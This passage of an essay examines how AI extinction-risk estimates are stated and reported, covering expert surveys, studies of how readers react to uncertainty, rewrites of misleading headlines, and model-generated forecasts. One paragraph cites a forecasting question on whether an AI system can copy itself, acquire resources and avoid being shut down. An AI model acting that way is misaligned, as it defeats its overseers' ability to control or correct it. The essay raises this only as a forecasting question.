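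Nobody appears to have tested whether readers draw that conclusion from a percentage about AI. Leaving out the number also has a drawback, because readers of a phrase such as "serious risk" supply their own. Keeping the percentage and adding that it is a personal judgment would be simpler and would directly address Gold's complaint.

Harford objects that even a correct probability may not be useful. He cites a mainframe manufacturer that had carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the company hadn't thought seriously about whether laptops and game consoles would supply that power instead. Similarly, knowing that the risk of extinction was exactly 10% wouldn't help a legislator choose between safety tests and a ban. That is a good reason to discuss how a disaster might happen, but a legislator could still use the probability to decide how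 urgent the subject is.

### The case for giving them

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace replies to such criticism that policy already depends on guesses about the future. Whether a government rushes a technology or regulates it, it is betting on the size of the benefits and harms. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of decision-makers. She doesn't consider the informed guesses reliable, and would rather they lead to closer study of the problem than have anyone act on the exact numbers.

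Her argument counts against the idea that officials can avoid guessing by ignoring forecasts. It doesn't show that AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is closer to the truth than an official's private guess, since nobody can check either.

Ezra Karger made a more practical case for numbers in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He said people in congressional hearings on AI tend to assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely state the probability they are starting from. Published estimates let people explain how far they disagree. He compared them to surveys of economists' inflation forecasts, which have tracked changes in expectations since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect because official statistics soon show whether an inflation forecast was right.

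Numerical estimates can reveal where people disagree about AI risk. Karger's institute ran a project with 22 participants, some concerned about AI and some skeptical. The two groups' estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, yet both thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by then. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, which would have been hard to discover if participants had only called the risk "serious" or "overblown."

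The groups identified their disagreement but did not resolve it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes their search for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between their risk estimates by only about 1 point. Another question was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this a chance of about 1%, but said in advance that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

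Karger admitted that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation, and easier to rely on analysts who can describe the causes. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view.

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, tries to give such an explanation in public. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He sorts the arguments into layers, starting with the objections that occur to most newcomers, then the usual replies, then the answers to those replies. His main objection in early 2025 was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his earlier arguments in the bottom layer and says he is too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

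Readers can disagree with a step in an argument like this, which they can't do with a bare percentage. But the argument doesn't determine a number, since two people could accept every step and still arrive at 2% and 40%.

Gowers also shows that a decision may not require knowing the total risk. If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, whether the total risk was 1% or 30%. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, because cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth would save about 800,000. The size of the reduction is still a guess, and few surveys ask about it.

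### How readers react to ranges and disagreement

Communicators sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They presented facts on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly. Most of the reduction came from uncertainty expressed in words, so a numerical range seems safer.

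That result may not extend to extinction estimates. An unemployment rate has a true value, and statisticians can calculate how far a survey's estimate is likely to be from it. The range of 0.25% to 12% among the tournament's AI experts shows how much people disagreed. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that numerical error ranges usually had positive effects or none, while disagreement among scientists often had negative ones. Michael Smithson (1999) found that people preferred sources that agreed on a vague estimate to sources that gave precise but conflicting ones.

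Audiences also explain expert disagreement differently. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) asked Americans why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts in seven fields. People with less education, or who said they knew little about the topic, were most likely to blame incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to suspect financial or ideological bias, while the most educated tended to mention the complexity of the world. Writing only that "experts disagree" could therefore confirm whatever a reader already suspects. Adding a reason, such as that skeptics expect dangerous AI to take longer, should make this less likely.

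Giving only the highest and lowest estimates may also lead readers to focus too much on the highest. In a study of environmental hazards, Kip Viscusi (1997) found that people who received two conflicting risk estimates put too much weight on the higher one. Someone who reads that estimates of AI risk run from 0% to 99.99% may mostly remember the 99.99%. The middle half of a group's answers gives a better idea of what its members think.

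### What a fair statement includes

The research and the disputes so far suggest that a fair statement of AI extinction risk should include:

- The outcome, in words specific enough to show what would count. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could be similarly bad to extinction, a fair question about the phrase that Samuel Marks of Anthropic used.
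- The deadline, preferably as a year, because "this decade" and "within a decade" can be six years apart.
- Any condition, such as rapid AI progress or no new regulation.
- Whose estimate it is, and for a survey, how many people answered and what question they saw.
- The spread of the answers, or how unsure a single forecaster is.
- The basis, whether a calculation, a comparison with past events or personal judgment.

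A headline has no room for all six, but it can usually fit the outcome, the deadline and the source, and the article can supply the rest in its opening paragraphs. A writer who can't find one of the six should tell readers it is missing instead of guessing.

### Five statements, rewritten

Shendruk's greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030" has the wrong deadline and presents Hubinger's opinion as a property of the world. A better version would be:

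Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally thinks AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans within the next decade. Other people's estimates range from far below 1% to almost 100%.

The headline of EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) ends "at One in Three". It includes the outcome, the deadline and the source, which is better than most. But Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also said, "It depends on what we do next." That could mean that one in three already allows for the different things people might do, or that it is the risk if nobody slows AI development. An interviewer should have asked for the estimate with and without a slowdown. Until someone does, the most that a writer can fairly say is:

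Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, estimates a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, but says the chance depends on what people do next.

Even professional forecasters make such mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) states that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction" within the next few decades. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. The post then contrasts his figure with experts' estimates for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from the definitions. It could have read:

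> Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, without saying exactly what that would involve.

"AI researchers say there is a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" is a typical summary of the AI Impacts survey. Grace warns in the FAQ that leaving out "disempowerment" and keeping only "extinction" can mislead. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and she thinks the share of their estimates that refers to literal extinction may be low. The word may also make readers think of different causes than "disempowerment" would. A fairer summary is:

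In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Almost half gave at least 10%. These are personal judgments, and the question didn't specify a time period.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a "one-in-five chance" that within five years AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm "that could kill millions". Gaining a capability and killing people are very different events. The underlying study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts in three rounds about 24 separate risks. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, but financial losses above $100 billion also counted, even if nobody died. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the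 risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the main results also assume that companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) did better by giving the full definition of catastrophe in its second sentence. Axios could have written:

In late 2025, 272 AI experts judged on average that each of 18 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy.

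The rewritten statements are all less striking than the original. Two of them also show that the speaker left out information readers need to judge how much to trust the number.

### Ranges and scenarios

A range is a good alternative to a headline number for a single forecaster who is unsure, as long as readers know what it means. A range of 1% to 20% for unemployment would probably contain the true rate, but a one-time event such as extinction has no rate that anyone could later measure. The forecaster could instead explain the range as the values their estimate might plausibly reach after another year of study. To compare the expected cost of two policies, officials would still need a single number from the range.

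Another option is to describe a scenario and estimate its consequences. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers can estimate what an attack would cost without agreeing on how likely it is. The method suits a cyberattack on the power grid better than it suits extinction, which would leave no insurers or policyholders. Detailed scenarios can also mislead, because a danger tends to seem more probable once people can picture it.

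Scenarios are also useful for stating conditions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, which shows readers how much the pace matters. A future in which nobody tries to reduce the risk is harder to define. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists can calculate what happens without efforts to cut emissions, whereas AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A forecast "without safety measures" may therefore describe a world that nobody expects.

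In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about which future events would change their views of AI risk. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. A newspaper could use such questions to report which events would make an expert more or less worried, so that readers could watch for them.

### Forecasting harms that people can check

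Forecasts of smaller harms have the advantage that someone can score them. Even Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used extinction estimates at all to prefer superforecasters' estimates to AI experts'. Todd's comparison weakens that advice, though predicting how fast AI will improve is different from predicting whether it will kill people.

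The most ambitious attempt to forecast both large and small harms is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short explanations every week. The published forecast is the median of four models from different families. On September 10, 2026, the project gave these probabilities of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

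| Cause | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Harford reported the risk from AI by 2050 as under 5%, perhaps using figures from a later week. The human experts on the institute's panel had answered a similar question a few months earlier, putting the risk from AI at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Overall, the models were considerably more pessimistic than the experts, but they disagreed with one another. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

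AIRO does well on most of the six items a fair statement needs. It defines the outcome, gives several deadlines, shows each model's answer and publishes new forecasts often enough for readers to follow changes. It also includes forecasts under different conditions. Under the assumption that AI would advance faster than expected over the next six months, the models' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were about 1.4 times as high.

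The basis for an AI model's estimate is harder to judge. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends beyond traditional forecasting questions, including to conditional forecasts. AI models may also share errors because they learn from much of the same text. They can also find published estimates by searching the web, so a model that agrees with an expert may not have reached its estimate independently.

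The smaller harms that AIRO tracks will eventually help readers judge the models' other forecasts, which they will know to distrust if AI incidents turn out to be much more or less common than predicted. These harms also need careful definitions. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which treats one death as equal to $2.2 million, so a headline about "an event as bad as 100,000 deaths" could describe a purely financial loss.

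It is less clear how much we can learn about extinction risk from small harms. We can learn about large asteroid impacts from small ones because physics connects the two, but a rise in AI-assisted fraud may have little to do with the chance that people lose control of AI. A serious accident might even lower the risk. Some members of the institute's expert panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.
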